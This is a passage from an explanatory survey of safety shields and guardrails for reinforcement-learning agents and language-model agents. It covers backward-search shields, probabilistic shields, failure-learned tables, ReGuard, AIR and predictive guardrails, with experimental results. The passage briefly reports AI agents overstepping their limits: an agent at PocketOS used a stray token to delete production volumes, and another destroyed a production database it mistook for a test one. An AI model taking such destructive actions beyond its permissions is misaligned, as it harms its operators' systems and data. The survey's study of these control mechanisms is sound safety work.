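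The jump from 3 to 6 is impossible in the original model, so a monitor could treat it as an alarm. Alshiekh and colleagues' shield instead stops blocking actions after such a jump. The shield only has to work in environments that fit the model, so their construction counts any sequence the model rules out as a win for the system, and after that no action can lose the game. As long as the environment fits the model, the shield blocks any action that could lead to a violation under some behavior the model allows.

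A company selling the controller could promise, before anyone fills the first tank, that the tank will never overflow while the inflow stays between 1 and 2. The promise doesn't cover a customer whose water pressure rises and pushes the inflow above 2, so that customer would be the first to suffer a failure.

Such conditions are easy to overlook when they concern what the system can perceive. Koenighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep a system out of states marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system has classified an object correctly. If a driverless car's camera misses a pedestrian, the shield works from a state that is safer than the real one.

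Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their approach is that it needs a model describing, at least approximately, which actions are unsafe in which situations. They argue that this is unavoidable if the safe actions depend on the situation, since there would be no other way to know which actions to allow. Nine years later, the need for a model is still the main obstacle. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, released software that connects shields to the standard tools for training agents, and they describe writing the model as the requirement that remains. This requires a specialised modelling language and the skill to leave out irrelevant detail without losing the guarantee. Their software writes the model automatically, but only for a family of small grid worlds that they built for the purpose.

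### Before or after the choice

When the small tank is at level 4 with its valve closed, a pre-shield offers the agent only "stay closed", while a post-shield lets it choose "open" and then changes the choice to "stay closed".

The choice between a pre-shield and a post-shield mostly affects learning. A pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that can accept a list of forbidden actions. A post-shield works with any agent, including one that has finished learning and has no information about the shield. But when a post-shield replaces an action, the outcome no longer comes from the action the agent chose. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest either penalizing the agent for the blocked action or assigning that action the reward the replacement earned.

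If the blocked choice gets the reward, the agent has no reason to stop making it. If the agent is punished instead, it will probably learn to avoid the choice, but there is no guarantee. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay on after training in either case. In *Safety Through Permissibility*, Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024) report that a simulated car trained behind a precomputed shield often let its momentum carry it close to the edge of the road. They attribute this to the car relying on the shield instead of learning what its actions lead to. The car's safe driving throughout training would not justify a manufacturer removing the shield at release, because the shield was what had kept the car safe.

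A post-shield can replace an unsafe action with a fixed fallback or with the least risky action available. To make the shield interfere less, Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent submit several actions in order of preference, and the shield carries out the first safe one.

### The experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tested the method in four simulated settings, one of which had two versions, on a desktop computer.

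| Setting | What the shield prevents | Time to compute the shield | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 9×9 grid with bombs | Hitting a wall, or staying on a bomb for more than two steps | 2 seconds | Only unshielded robots broke the rules |
| Robot on a 15×9 grid with a moving opponent | Hitting a wall or the opponent | 0.6 seconds | Only unshielded robots broke the rules |
| Car driving around a block | Hitting a wall | 2 seconds | The unshielded car was still crashing at the end, and the shielded one never crashed |
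| Submarine in the video game Seaquest | Running out of oxygen, or surfacing too early without any divers | Not given | No violations, and about the same score as without a shield |
| The 100-litre water tank | Overflowing, running dry, or switching the valve too soon | Under 1 second | Both versions found the best policy, the shielded one much sooner |

The shields took little computation, partly because they needed little information. The car moved in a space of 480 by 480 pixels and could turn up to 7.5 degrees at each step, but its shield tracked only which sides had a wall less than 60 pixels away. Shielding also sped up learning in most of the tests. On the larger grid, only a robot that submitted three ranked actions and received no penalty for blocked ones found the best route.

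All of these shields had accurate information. The grid models matched the grids exactly, and in Seaquest the shield read the oxygen level and depth directly from the simulator, while the learner saw only the screen images. The experiments are good evidence that a shield with a correct model enforces its rule without making the agent perform worse. They don't test how hard it is to build a correct model of a real tank or car.

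### Allowing some risk

If the environment can do its worst at every step, there may be no safe action left. Koenighofer and colleagues give the case of a drone that shares the sky with other aircraft, any of which could in principle swerve into it. A *probabilistic shield* uses a model with probabilities and allows a small risk. Its designer chooses a *horizon*, the number of steps h to look ahead, and a *risk threshold* ε. The risk of taking action a in state s is

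risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · m(s′, h − 1)

where P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the action leads to state s′, and m(s′, h − 1) is the lowest probability of failure over the remaining steps that any way of acting could achieve from there. The shield allows the action if its risk is at most ε. The horizon has to be finite in many cases, because small risks per step add up.

The same method works for the small tank. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an open valve adds 3 in 1% of steps and otherwise adds 1 or 2 with equal chance. The risk of opening the valve is zero at level 1, 0.01% at level 2, 1% at level 3 and about 26% at level 4. A threshold of 0.1% allows opening at levels 1 and 2, and a threshold of 1% also allows it at level 3.

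In one of Koenighofer and colleagues' demonstrations, a simulated drone delivers a package among buildings, with a 5% chance at each step that the wind pushes it off course. With a threshold of zero over 20 steps, the drone took a long detour around the buildings and earned less reward. With a threshold of 3% or 5%, it flew between them, slightly further from the walls than an unshielded drone, and learned faster than it did with no shield or a threshold of zero.

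These shields have a flaw that the review describes. Suppose the chance of failure within four steps is limited to 10%, and an agent can take a risky action B once without breaking that limit. At each step the shield checks whether the limit would hold if the agent took B now and then behaved as safely as possible. It always would, so the shield allows B every time. If each B carries a 10% risk, an agent that takes it four times has a 34% chance of failing. With the tank and a 1% threshold, each opening at level 3 passes the check, but after a hundred of them the chance of an overflow is 63%.

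Koenighofer and colleagues chose this behaviour over alternatives they knew of. A shield could keep count of the risks the agent has already taken, but such shields tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and they block actions because of dangers the agent has already survived. A shield could also forbid B, but in other models that rule would leave the agent with no allowed actions.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that no shield design completely avoids the trade-off between enforcing a safety limit and not interfering with agents that are within it. In their counterexample, chance sends the agent to one of two places with equal probability. Each place has a safe action and a fatal one, and the limit on failure is 50%. An agent that would take the fatal action in only one place is within the limit, but an agent that would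 take it in both is certain to fail. When the agent chooses the fatal action, the shield has no information about what it would have done in the other place. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with an agent that may be within the limit. If it allows the fatal action in both places, an agent that would take it in both exceeds the limit.

The problem disappears when the limit is zero. Heck and colleagues confirm that the classical shield, which the backward search produces, then keeps every agent safe and never interferes with one that is already safe. Shielding therefore gives its clearest guarantee for harms that must never happen, provided the model contains a way to act with no risk.

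Heck and colleagues also measured how far common shields miss a nonzero limit. One type allows an action if it raises the lowest achievable risk by no more than a set amount. They tested it with a 1% limit on an agent that manages a battery-powered device and ignores safety. The shield allowed every action, so the agent failed 47.9% of the time, the same as without a shield. In a drone task with a 20% limit, this type of shield again allowed every action, and the drone crashed 24% of the time. Heck and colleagues' own shield kept the crash rate at 20% and allowed 66% of the drone's actions, while the zero-risk shield allowed 21%.

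One version of their shield starts out allowing only the safest actions and loosens as it collects experience. After each episode, it adds the choices it saw the agent make, as long as the total risk stays within the limit. It can change without a failure because it learns which choices the agent would make and computes their risk from the model. They prove that if the shield updated in the middle of an episode instead, the agent could exceed the limit.

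### How large a model can be

Koenighofer and colleagues write that the best methods handle environments with billions of states, and that real applications may need far more. Each moving object multiplies the number of states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) computes shields for the video game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase them. A full model of one maze has about 10^50 states. Most of them differ only in which dots are left, which doesn't affect whether a ghost catches the player. Leaving out the dots reduced the model to about 10^12 states.

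That was still too many, so they looked only ten steps ahead, ignored ghosts too far away to arrive in that time, and calculated the danger from each ghost separately. This split the problem into many models of about a million states each. The largest maze needed about 270,000 separate calculations and almost six hours on a single processor core.

Jansen and colleagues wrote their rule in advance but learned part of the model by watching how the ghosts moved in small mazes and using the frequencies as probabilities. They set the threshold relative to the safest available action, so the shield still allowed at least one action when every option was dangerous.

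With the shield, the share of games won during training rose from 4% to 84% in a small maze with one ghost. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, the average score rose from −129 to 340, but the player won no games with or without the shield. The shield looked only ten steps ahead to make the calculation possible, and that was too few to keep the ghosts from surrounding the player. In a warehouse simulation, where a forklift had to avoid other forklifts, Jansen and colleagues saved more computation by shielding only the crossings near the exit, where traffic was heaviest. Shielding eight crossings raised the success rate from 16% to 71%, and shielding more added very little.

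Other researchers try to divide the model without losing any of it. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025), which deals with agents that can see only some of their surroundings, splits the model into connected parts and computes their shields in parallel. Pranger and Könighofer's 2026 software still lists every state individually, which restricts it to small problems.

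### Rules and models with gaps

Politowicz and colleagues build a shield without a model. The designer lists some actions that are obviously wrong in certain situations and leaves the rest to learning. For a cart balancing a pole, the list forbids pushing the cart the wrong way once the pole leans more than 3 degrees and is still falling. For the simulated car, it forbids steering further outwards once the car is more than halfway from the centre of the road to the edge, and the shield reverses any such steering. The shielded car learned to stay on the road in 40 episodes, while an unshielded learner struggled to do so at all.

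Such a list is easy to write, and it judges each action on the spot, like PlanetScale's ban on deletions without a WHERE clause. Politowicz and colleagues admit that it guarantees safety for only one step. A driver who turns too late will leave the road even if every later action is correct. They say this of shields in general, but it isn't true of one computed by backward search, which blocks the opening at level 4 for this reason. Without a model, their shield can't look ahead. Other researchers have a program learn the shield from failures, so it can't protect against the first failure either.

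*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) keeps the model but does not fix all of its numbers in advance. The designer states limits within which an unknown quantity must lie and proves the shield safe for any such limits. The program then narrows the limits as it collects observations. The tank's controller could start by assuming an inflow of up to 3 and opening only at level 1. If measurements then established a limit of 2, it could open at levels 2 and 3 as well. The definition of unsafe stays the same throughout. The shield is strictest at the start and can allow more actions as the limits narrow.

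*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) covers the case where the model turns out to be wrong. Its specification separates *assumptions* about the environment from *guarantees* about the system. If a monitor detects a broken assumption, it pauses the agent while a program weakens the assumption to fit what happened and computes a new shield. If no shield can keep all the guarantees under the weaker assumption, the program weakens a guarantee too.

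One test of the repairing shield used a pump in a mine. The pump must run when the water is high and must stay off when there is methane, which it could ignite. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. With an ordinary shield that enforced both rules, the agent met the specification in every training run but in none of the later runs, where the assumption failed. With the repairing shield, it met the repaired specification every time and earned almost the same reward. A second test, in the game Seaquest, made oxygen run out twice as fast below a certain level. Agents with ordinary shields almost always failed. Agents with the repairing shield never ran out of oxygen, though their average score was 59, compared with 225 before the change.

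The repaired mine rule no longer requires the pump to run in high water when methane is present. The repair weakens the protection against flooding to keep the protection against explosions. That is probably the right choice, but a mine operator would want to make it in advance. Repairs can weaken the guarantees but never strengthen them, so a product with this kind of shield can loosen its own limits while in use. A person can at least read the changes.

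Georgescu and colleagues also wanted to guarantee that high water would always clear eventually. Their software showed that no controller could guarantee this if methane might stay forever, so they had to add an assumption that the mine is sometimes free of methane for two steps in a row. An ordinary controller would have relied on the same assumption without anyone writing it down.

Repair also depends on detecting the broken assumption before the harm occurs. In the small tank, the jump from 3 to 6 would leave one step to drop the holding rule and close the valve early. But the shield also lets a valve that has finished its holding period stay open at level 5. If the inflow first reaches 3 at that point, the level goes straight to 8, and the monitor detects the broken assumption and the overflow in the same step.

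## Shields learned from failures in training and simulation

Computing a shield from a written rule requires a model of the environment, which is often unavailable. Designers can instead let an agent fail, record what it did, and block that action from then on. If they do this in a laboratory or a simulator, the failures do little harm and the product can ship with the shield in place.

### A table of fatal actions

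Shperberg and colleagues built a very simple shield of this kind, called ShieldPPO. PPO, short for proximal policy optimization, is a standard algorithm for training agents by trial and reward. ShieldPPO adds a table T, which starts out empty. Whenever action a in state s proves catastrophic, the program adds the pair (s, a) to the table, and the shield scores it 0 from then on:

S(s, a) = 0 if (s, a) is in T, and 1 otherwise

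The program applies these scores to the agent's probabilities with the formula given earlier. If every action in s scores 0, a default policy, such as doing nothing, takes over. The hypothetical database agent that deleted a volume with probability 0.2 when stuck would keep that probability until it had deleted one. After that, the probability in that state would be zero for this agent and every other agent using the same table.

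The table blocks an action only when the current state exactly matches a recorded one. On a road, where speeds and distances vary continuously, a car practically never returns to the same state, so the table would almost never block anything. It also grows with every mistake. Shperberg and colleagues discuss a trained classifier as an alternative. It has a fixed size and can recognise situations that resemble recorded ones, but it can also block safe actions and let an agent repeat a recorded mistake. Their training method teaches the classifier to score state-action pairs in the table near 0 and all other pairs near 1, so fatal actions that no agent has tried yet serve as examples of safe ones.

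They also mention a Bloom filter, which stores a set compactly in a fixed amount of memory. A lookup always finds a stored entry but sometimes also matches one that was never added.

| Shield | Can a recorded mistake recur? | Can it block a safe action? | Does it cover similar cases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact table | No | No, if every entry is right | No |
| Bloom filter | No | Yes, by chance | No |
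| Trained classifier | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Table and classifier together | No | Yes | Yes |

Shperberg and colleagues tested only the exact table. Their test world, LavaGrid, is a small grid in which an agent walks from a start to a goal. About 94% of episodes have no lava. In the rest, some tiles hold lava, and stepping on lava ends the episode. Lava is more likely on tiles along the best route, and it comes in three types: common, scarce and very rare. These rules allow about 2 × 10²⁵ layouts, a few common and nearly all extremely rare.

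The agent can't see the lava. It receives a label for the layout it is in, and the rarest layouts share one label. The designers hid the lava so that the agent could not generalise from one danger to another. Lava on one tile might stand for a dog running in front of a car and lava on the next for a patch of ice, and learning to avoid dogs doesn't teach a driver to handle ice.

The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 1,000 for stepping on lava. Ignoring a smaller reward for each step, its average reward is positive only if it hits lava on fewer than about one trip in a hundred. Shperberg and colleagues compared ShieldPPO with plain PPO and three safe-learning algorithms, one of them at two caution settings, and averaged five runs of each. Only ShieldPPO found the best policy. Constrained policy optimization, one of those three, settled on a decent but inferior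 route. Plain PPO and the most cautious algorithm mostly learned not to move, and the cautious one therefore made even fewer mistakes than ShieldPPO. Every algorithm except ShieldPPO repeated at least one mistake within the first 200 episodes.

ShieldPPO never repeated a mistake because its table makes repetition impossible. An ordinary learner given a penalty of 1,000 for a mistake learns to avoid the whole route, whereas the table removes one action and leaves the rest of the route as attractive as before. The table also carries over to new tasks. When the goal could be in any of three corners, ShieldPPO learned to reach all of them after about 30,000 steps on average, while every other algorithm ended up standing still.

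In another test, ten agents each faced their own sequence of layouts. When they shared one table, they reached the best policy about ten times faster than with ten separate tables, and they made fewer mistakes as a group. This speed-up is about what one would expect if ten agents fill a table ten times as fast as one. For a fleet of cars, the main attraction of learning from failures is that one car's crash changes the behaviour of all the others by the next morning.

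### One failure for every kind of hazard

The shared table still needs one failure for each entry, and with a long tail of rare hazards those failures add up. Suppose a trip meets hazard k with probability pₖ, and the fleet always fails the first time it meets a hazard and never again. After n trips, the expected number of failures on the next trip is

Σₖ pₖ · (1 − pₖ)ⁿ

A promise that no accident will happen twice can be true and still be worth little to customers if there are many rare hazards. Two hypothetical fleets both start with a 1% chance of failure per trip. One faces ten hazards, each turning up once in 1,000 trips. After 10,000 trips it has almost certainly met all ten, with one failure for each, and its table is complete. The other faces 1,000 hazards, each turning up once in 100,000 trips. After 10,000 trips it has had about 95 failures, and its failure rate has fallen only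 from 1% to 0.9%. After 100,000 trips it has had about 630 failures, and the rate is still 0.37%.

Shperberg and colleagues make three assumptions that they call strong: the world consists of discrete states, the table fits in memory, and the agent learns at once which action was the catastrophic one. The last is the hardest to meet outside a toy world. They give the example of a chain of states:

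s₁ → s₂ → s₃ → … → sₙ

In every state the agent has two actions, and both lead to the next state. Only sₙ is a disaster, but the agent is certain to reach it once it enters s₁. The action that led into s₁ therefore causes the disaster, which happens n − 1 steps after the agent enters the chain.

Suppose the chain has ten states and a program blocks only the last action before each crash. After two crashes it has blocked both actions in s₉, which doesn't help, because an agent in s₉ can no longer avoid crashing. If the program then treats s₉ itself as a disaster, it needs two more crashes to block both actions in s₈, and so on backwards. It blocks the action that made the crash unavoidable only after the nineteenth crash. A program with a model of the environment finds that action by backward search, without any crashes.

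Chance makes this harder. If an action causes a disaster only occasionally, a single run is weak evidence about whether the action is safe, whether or not it ends in a crash. ShieldPPO avoids these problems because the simulation provides the correct label after each action. To get such labels in practice, Shperberg and colleagues suggest running the episode backwards in a simulator to find the point after which the disaster was unavoidable, or having human experts investigate, as they already do after plane crashes.

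*A Rule-Based Shield* (Shperberg, Liu and colleagues, 2022) relies on an outside expert to identify mistakes, since the agent learns only that a crash has happened. The expert studies the record of the run, identifies the mistake and writes one or more general rules that must block it without ever blocking a safe action. After a rear-end collision, for example, the expert might supply rules that prevent all rear-end collisions. In a simulated highway with several driving tasks, fewer than thirty such rules were enough to prevent every collision that had occurred in training. The method beat both ShieldPPO and a version of it adapted to continuous states.

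An expert who writes a rule to prevent all rear-end collisions after seeing a crash is doing the same work as a designer who writes a specification in advance. Shperberg and colleagues argue that the crash makes the job much easier, because nobody has to foresee every mistake. "Never collide" is simple to write in advance, but checking in heavy traffic whether an action might eventually break it takes too much computation. They expect the experts' work to shrink exponentially as new mistakes become scarce. The sum above supports this for common hazards. A rare hazard's share of the failures also shrinks exponentially, but so slowly that a fleet may be retired before the experts have seen the hazard.

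### Failing in a simulator

Simulated car crashes hurt nobody, so designers can allow thousands of them. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) used simulated failures to train a shield for agents built on language models in *From Refusal to Recovery*, published in July 2026 in the proceedings of IASEAI, an AI safety conference. They object that most guardrails for such agents judge the text of a single output and refuse if it looks bad. A car heading for an obstacle at speed needs a different action, and refusing to steer can cause the crash.

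Their guardrail, ReGuard, has a monitor that predicts whether an action will lead to a violation later on, and a fallback policy that replaces the action if so. The designer supplies a margin ℓ(s), the distance between state s and failure, which is negative once failure has occurred. On the road, the margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. In an online shop, it is the user's budget minus the total in the cart. The *safety value* of a situation z is

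V(z) = max over policies of [ min over t ≥ 0 of ℓ(sₜ) ]

This is the closest the system will come to failure if it does everything it can to stay away from it. If the car's best remaining path misses the obstacle by 30 centimetres, V is 0.3. If every path hits the obstacle, V is negative, even though the car hasn't touched anything yet. An action a that leads to state s′ and situation z′ gets the score

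Q(z, a) = min{ ℓ(s′), expected V(z′) }

The guardrail allows the action if Q is above zero. Otherwise the fallback policy, which favours the actions with the highest Q, takes over.

A shield computed by backward search is used to answer the same question. ReGuard estimates V from simulated trials instead of working through every state. It can therefore take a description of a road or a web page as input, where no one could list every state, but its estimates are approximate and have no guarantee. Pandya and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to produce the scores. The driving version took 66 hours on one graphics card and the shopping version 150.

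In the driving test, the system steers a car past two obstacles by choosing between left, right and straight ahead, using only a written description of its position. Each guardrail drove the whole way by itself:

| Guardrail | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with direct access to the simulator's state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Fallback trained on labels from that filter | 81.9% | 16.2% |
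| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Fallback trained on a language model's judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, no extra training | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o, no extra training | 31.7% | 68.2% |

GPT-4o dates from 2024 and GPT-5 from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models would do. The comparison between the two fallback policies trained on labels is more informative. Both learned from labels that judged one action at a time. The policy whose labels came from a language model's guesses about the consequences scored 37 percentage points lower than the one whose labels came from a filter that had worked them out.

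ReGuard mostly erred by allowing unsafe actions. It rejected only 1% of the actions from which a good driver could still have recovered, but it recognised only 56% of the actions from which its own fallback policy went on to fail. Pandya and colleagues explain that the monitor overestimates how well the fallback policy can recover. A product team that wanted a minimum level of safety would probably raise the threshold above zero and accept more false blocks.

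They also used ReGuard as a shield that steps in only when its monitor predicts trouble. One guardrail protected three language models of different sizes without retraining and gave each the highest success rate of any guardrail tested. The main comparison was with a version of LlamaGuard, a safety classifier, that they had trained to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because it ended the simulation whenever it predicted a crash, which a real car can't do. Its success rate was no better than that of the unprotected agents. Adding a good fallback policy to this classifier barely helped, since even the best driver can't avoid a crash that is one step away. The monitor has to warn early enough for its particular fallback policy to work, so ReGuard learns the two together.

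The shopping test used only eight starting carts. The agent had to bring each cart below $50 and could remove at most five items before checkout. ReGuard succeeded with seven carts, and the untrained version of the same model succeeded with five. GPT-4o also succeeded with seven without any extra training, so a stronger general model may do as well as a specialized guardrail when the limit is as familiar as a budget.

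In the last test, the system advised a driver, played by another language model, who could ignore the advice. With ReGuard stepping in, the share of trips that ended safely at the goal rose from 45% to 64%. The share rose from 26% to 42% with a driver who listened only to urgent warnings, and ReGuard learned to stress the danger and write the manoeuvre in capitals. The test measured persuasion more than foresight, because Pandya and colleagues gave ReGuard the correct manoeuvre in its prompt.

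### Learning the model and then computing the shield

A program can also use failures to learn how the environment works and then compute a shield from that. Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022), in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, did this for an agent that crosses slippery grids with pits. The designers supply the rule, which is never to enter a pit, and choose what the program should observe about each tile: the terrain and whether there is a pit next to it. The program then repeats three steps:

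1. The agent explores for 1,000 episodes, and the program records what it observed and did.
2. The program arranges the records as a tree and merges branches whose continuations are statistically alike. The frequencies in the merged tree become the probabilities of an environment model.
3. From this model, the program computes a shield that blocks an action if its chance of avoiding a pit over the next two steps is less than 95% of the best action's chance.

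After each round, the shield draws on more data, and the agent uses the updated shield for the next 1,000 episodes. Tappler and colleagues ran 30 rounds on each of 24 grids, which covered three designs in eight sizes. On the smallest grids the shield made hardly any difference, and on one design it made none at any size, because the agents easily found a safe route without it. On the larger grids of the other two designs, shielded agents fell into fewer pits and learned faster. On the largest grid with walls, they found a reliable route after about 18,000 episodes, while unshielded agents had not found one after 30,000.

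On the grids where routes ran beside pits, nearly every early episode ended with the agent in a pit. Tappler and colleagues acknowledge that the agent "needs to experience some safety violations" to learn what is dangerous. These violations are necessary because the agent starts without a model, which is consistent with the theory of learning without prior knowledge.

The program also needs a rule for actions it has never seen in a given situation. During training, it assumes that an unknown action changes nothing, so the shield allows it. For the final shield, which stays on after training, Tappler and colleagues propose assuming that an unknown action leads straight to a violation, so the shield blocks it. The system thus allows unknown actions only while failures do little harm. A company could do the same, and the release date would be a natural time to switch.

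Blocking unknown actions doesn't protect against dangers that the records miss. Suppose a move makes the agent slip into a pit once in 200 tries. The chance that 100 recorded moves contain no slip is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. If they contain none, a model built from the frequencies in those records would put the chance of slipping at zero.

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) describes a safety filter for AI agents that use software tools. Engineers choose a few yes-or-no facts that describe the agent's situation, and a program estimates from logs how each action changes them. The method then computes the risk of irreversible harm over a whole set of models that fit the logs, rather than using only the best estimate. The resulting limit on risk holds, at a chosen level of confidence, for a task of bounded length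 and for any agent used with the filter. A company could therefore replace the language model without certifying the filter again. The limit caps the probability of harm but doesn't rule it out. If the chosen facts don't include "this volume holds production data", the filter can't treat that volume differently.

### Practising safety before exploring

A robot can learn to stay safe in simulation before it learns a task. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (Pecqueux-Guézenec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert, 2025) compares this to hikers, who can explore unknown country at little risk because they already know how not to fall. The method first trains a safety policy in simulation, starting it in many awkward positions. Then a second policy learns to reach goals. At each step, the system estimates how many steps the safety policy would need to return to a known safe region, based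 on the worst 10% of cases. It hands control to the safety policy if that number is too high or the system is too close to failure.

Pecqueux-Guézenec and colleagues tried this on a cart that balances a pole and on a simulated drone, both of which fail if they do nothing. The worst cart run made 27 mistakes over 500,000 steps, and the worst drone run made 7 over a million. Some runs made none. An ordinary learner made far more mistakes but reached about 98% of the cart's goals. The careful learner reached 70%, partly because some goals lay close to the edge of the track.

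The number of mistakes depended mostly on the pretraining. One safety policy for the cart protected three separate learners without a mistake, while another allowed more than 25. In the cart's failures, the safety policy took over too late. In a typical failure, the networks that estimate risk had produced sharply different estimates just beforehand, a sign that the pretraining had barely covered the situation. A stricter threshold eliminated mistakes in every run, but the cart then reached very few of its goals.

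These results are probably close to the best case. Pretraining and exploration used the same simulated cart and drone, so the safety policy faced the same physics it had practised on. A real drone would differ from its simulator, and mistakes occurred even without that difference.

### What a simulator leaves out

Learning from simulated failures can be seen as another way of specifying limits in advance, because a simulator can contain only what its builders put in. On this view, the learned limits have the same blind spots as a written rule.

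ReGuard's simulated road has two round obstacles that never move, and the margin counts only obstacles and road edges. The guardrail is therefore trained without pedestrians. In the simulated shop, the only possible failure is an overfull cart, so the guardrail can't learn to avoid a fraudulent seller. Pandya and colleagues list the need for a reliable simulator and a fixed specification as limitations of their method.

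But building a simulator takes less foresight than writing the rules. The builders have to describe how things move and what counts as harm, but they don't have to know which sequences of actions cause harm. For ReGuard, nobody specified how far before an obstacle a car has to start turning. A simulator can therefore reveal harmful sequences its builders didn't foresee, unless they didn't think to count the result as harm or the sequence depends on something they left out of the simulator.

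The PocketOS deletion depended on details that someone building a simulation of the company would have left out. To reproduce it, the simulation would have needed a forgotten token in an unrelated file and an old API path that deleted volumes immediately. The token would have been missing from the simulation because anyone who knew about it would have removed it from the company's real files.

An exact copy of the real system avoids this problem because it includes even the details nobody has noticed. But a copy is a good place for an agent to fail only if nothing in it can act on the real system. At PocketOS, the agent was working in a copy, the staging environment, when it found a token that also worked outside it.

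Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested guardrails that predict an action's consequences before an AI agent carries it out. One version ran each proposed action in a sandbox, a sealed copy of the agent's environment, and checked the actual result. On digital office tasks, an agent built on the model Qwen3.5-27B scored 84.7 out of 100 for staying within its limits with this guardrail, compared with 76.8 without one. The agent still broke some limits, because a step that is harmless in the sandbox can prepare a harmful one later.

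These guardrails usually have no simulator and instead use a language model to predict what will happen. This version scored 85.1 with the same agent, about the same as the sandbox. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the predictions with irrelevant text, the score rose by another 3.5 points while task completion fell by 10.5. At least some of the safety evidently came from obstructing the agent, regardless of what the guardrail predicted. Several of the models they tested also missed many more risks when predicting beyond the next action.

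Blocking actions based on predictions raised the safety score on office tasks for all four agent models, by about 3 to 10 points. On simulated household tasks, the share of tasks completed and confirmed safe rose for one model and fell for the other three. The guardrail used about six times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) on the office tasks and three times as many on the household ones. A learned prediction may be worth the extra tokens as an additional check, but these results don't support using it as the minimum safeguard.

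No training set covers every hazard, so a learned safety filter can rate an unfamiliar danger as safe with high confidence. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a filter that measures how uncertain its learned model is and treats high uncertainty as a failure to avoid in advance. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, calibrates the uncertainty threshold on data. In simulation and on a real robot arm, the filter steered away from known and unseen hazards and kept to actions that its model could predict.

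A filter like this blocks anything new, so gaps in the training data make the robot more cautious instead of causing an accident. But it depends on danger looking unfamiliar, which isn't always the case. The agent that destroyed a production database in July 2026 had mistaken it for a test database, and test databases were probably among the most familiar things it worked with.

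## Refusal rules learned from the mistakes of AI agents

Agents built on language models make mistakes that no simulator included, so several research groups let them learn from the tasks they carry out. Their systems turn a failure into a written rule or training data, either of which can cover similar cases, whereas ShieldPPO lists exact states. A written rule can also apply to cases it shouldn't, and a system can learn one from a false report.

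### One incident, one rule

Xiao and colleagues' system, AIR, works inside an agent's loop of planning and acting. Before the agent starts, a person writes a set of incident checks. Each check names a tool, describes a harm in plain language and gives a remedy. For example, one check for a household robot covers the pouring tool. If liquid gets on an electrical appliance, the remedy is to switch the appliance off and clean up the spill.

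Suppose the robot pours coffee over a television that is on:

1. AIR picks out the checks for the pouring tool and skips the rest.
2. The agent's language model looks at the state of the room and the recent steps, and decides whether the described harm has happened.
3. The agent switches off the television, cleans up and abandons the original task.
4. The agent writes a rule describing the kind of plan that led to the accident. From then on, AIR compares each new plan with the rule and blocks a match before the agent uses any tool.

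People therefore specify the harms in advance, and the agent learns which plans lead to them by carrying out those plans. If nobody wrote a check for some kind of harm, AIR doesn't register it as an incident and learns nothing from it. AIR is also less independent than a shield should be, because it enforces the block but the agent's own model determines whether a plan matches the rule.

Xiao and colleagues tested AIR on three types of agent, all running GPT-5: one that writes and runs code, a household robot in a simulator, and one that operates a web browser. They took the tasks from benchmarks of risky requests. Many tasks caused no incident, because the agent refused or wasn't able to do them. Adding up the results for each type of risk gives these totals:

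| Agent | Risky tasks | Incidents | Incidents detected | Incidents that the new rule then prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 750 | 567 | 542 | 535 |
| Household | 250 | 143 | 143 | 138 |
| Browser | 210 | 47 | 44 | 43 |

To look for false alarms, Xiao and colleagues ran 50 safe household tasks that closely resembled risky ones, such as microwaving a potato instead of a fork, and 35 safe browser tasks. AIR flagged none of them, but by the rule of three, no false alarms in 50 tasks is still consistent with a rate of up to about 6%, and the browser agent completed only 8 of its 35 tasks. The count also covers only safe tasks that AIR mistook for incidents, so it tests the checks that people wrote and provides little evidence about the blocking rules that the agent wrote afterwards.

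The checks also had an advantage because Xiao and colleagues wrote them from the benchmarks' own descriptions of each risk. When GPT-5 wrote the checks, detection was 85% for the code agent, 96% for the household agent and 89% for the browser agent. Some of its checks were too narrow, such as one for a metal fork in the microwave, which misses every other metal object. Others were so vague that they would raise false alarms.

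### The price of the first round

In another test, Xiao and colleagues ran 100 coding tasks, 100 household tasks and 50 browser tasks three times. The agents had no blocking rules in the first round. The rules written in that round applied in the second, and AIR could add to or refine them before the third.

| Agent | Incidents in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Rules at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
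| Code | 54 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Household | 67 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Browser | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

A handful of sentences prevented dozens of incidents. But the agents got the same tasks in every round, so the test shows that AIR prevents repeat incidents and gives only indirect evidence about new tasks.

Learning the 26 rules took 129 incidents in the first round. A live system could apply each rule as soon as the agent wrote it, so it would probably have fewer incidents. The household agent restored a safe state after 92% of incidents when it had a written remedy, compared with 81% when it had to work out the remedy itself.

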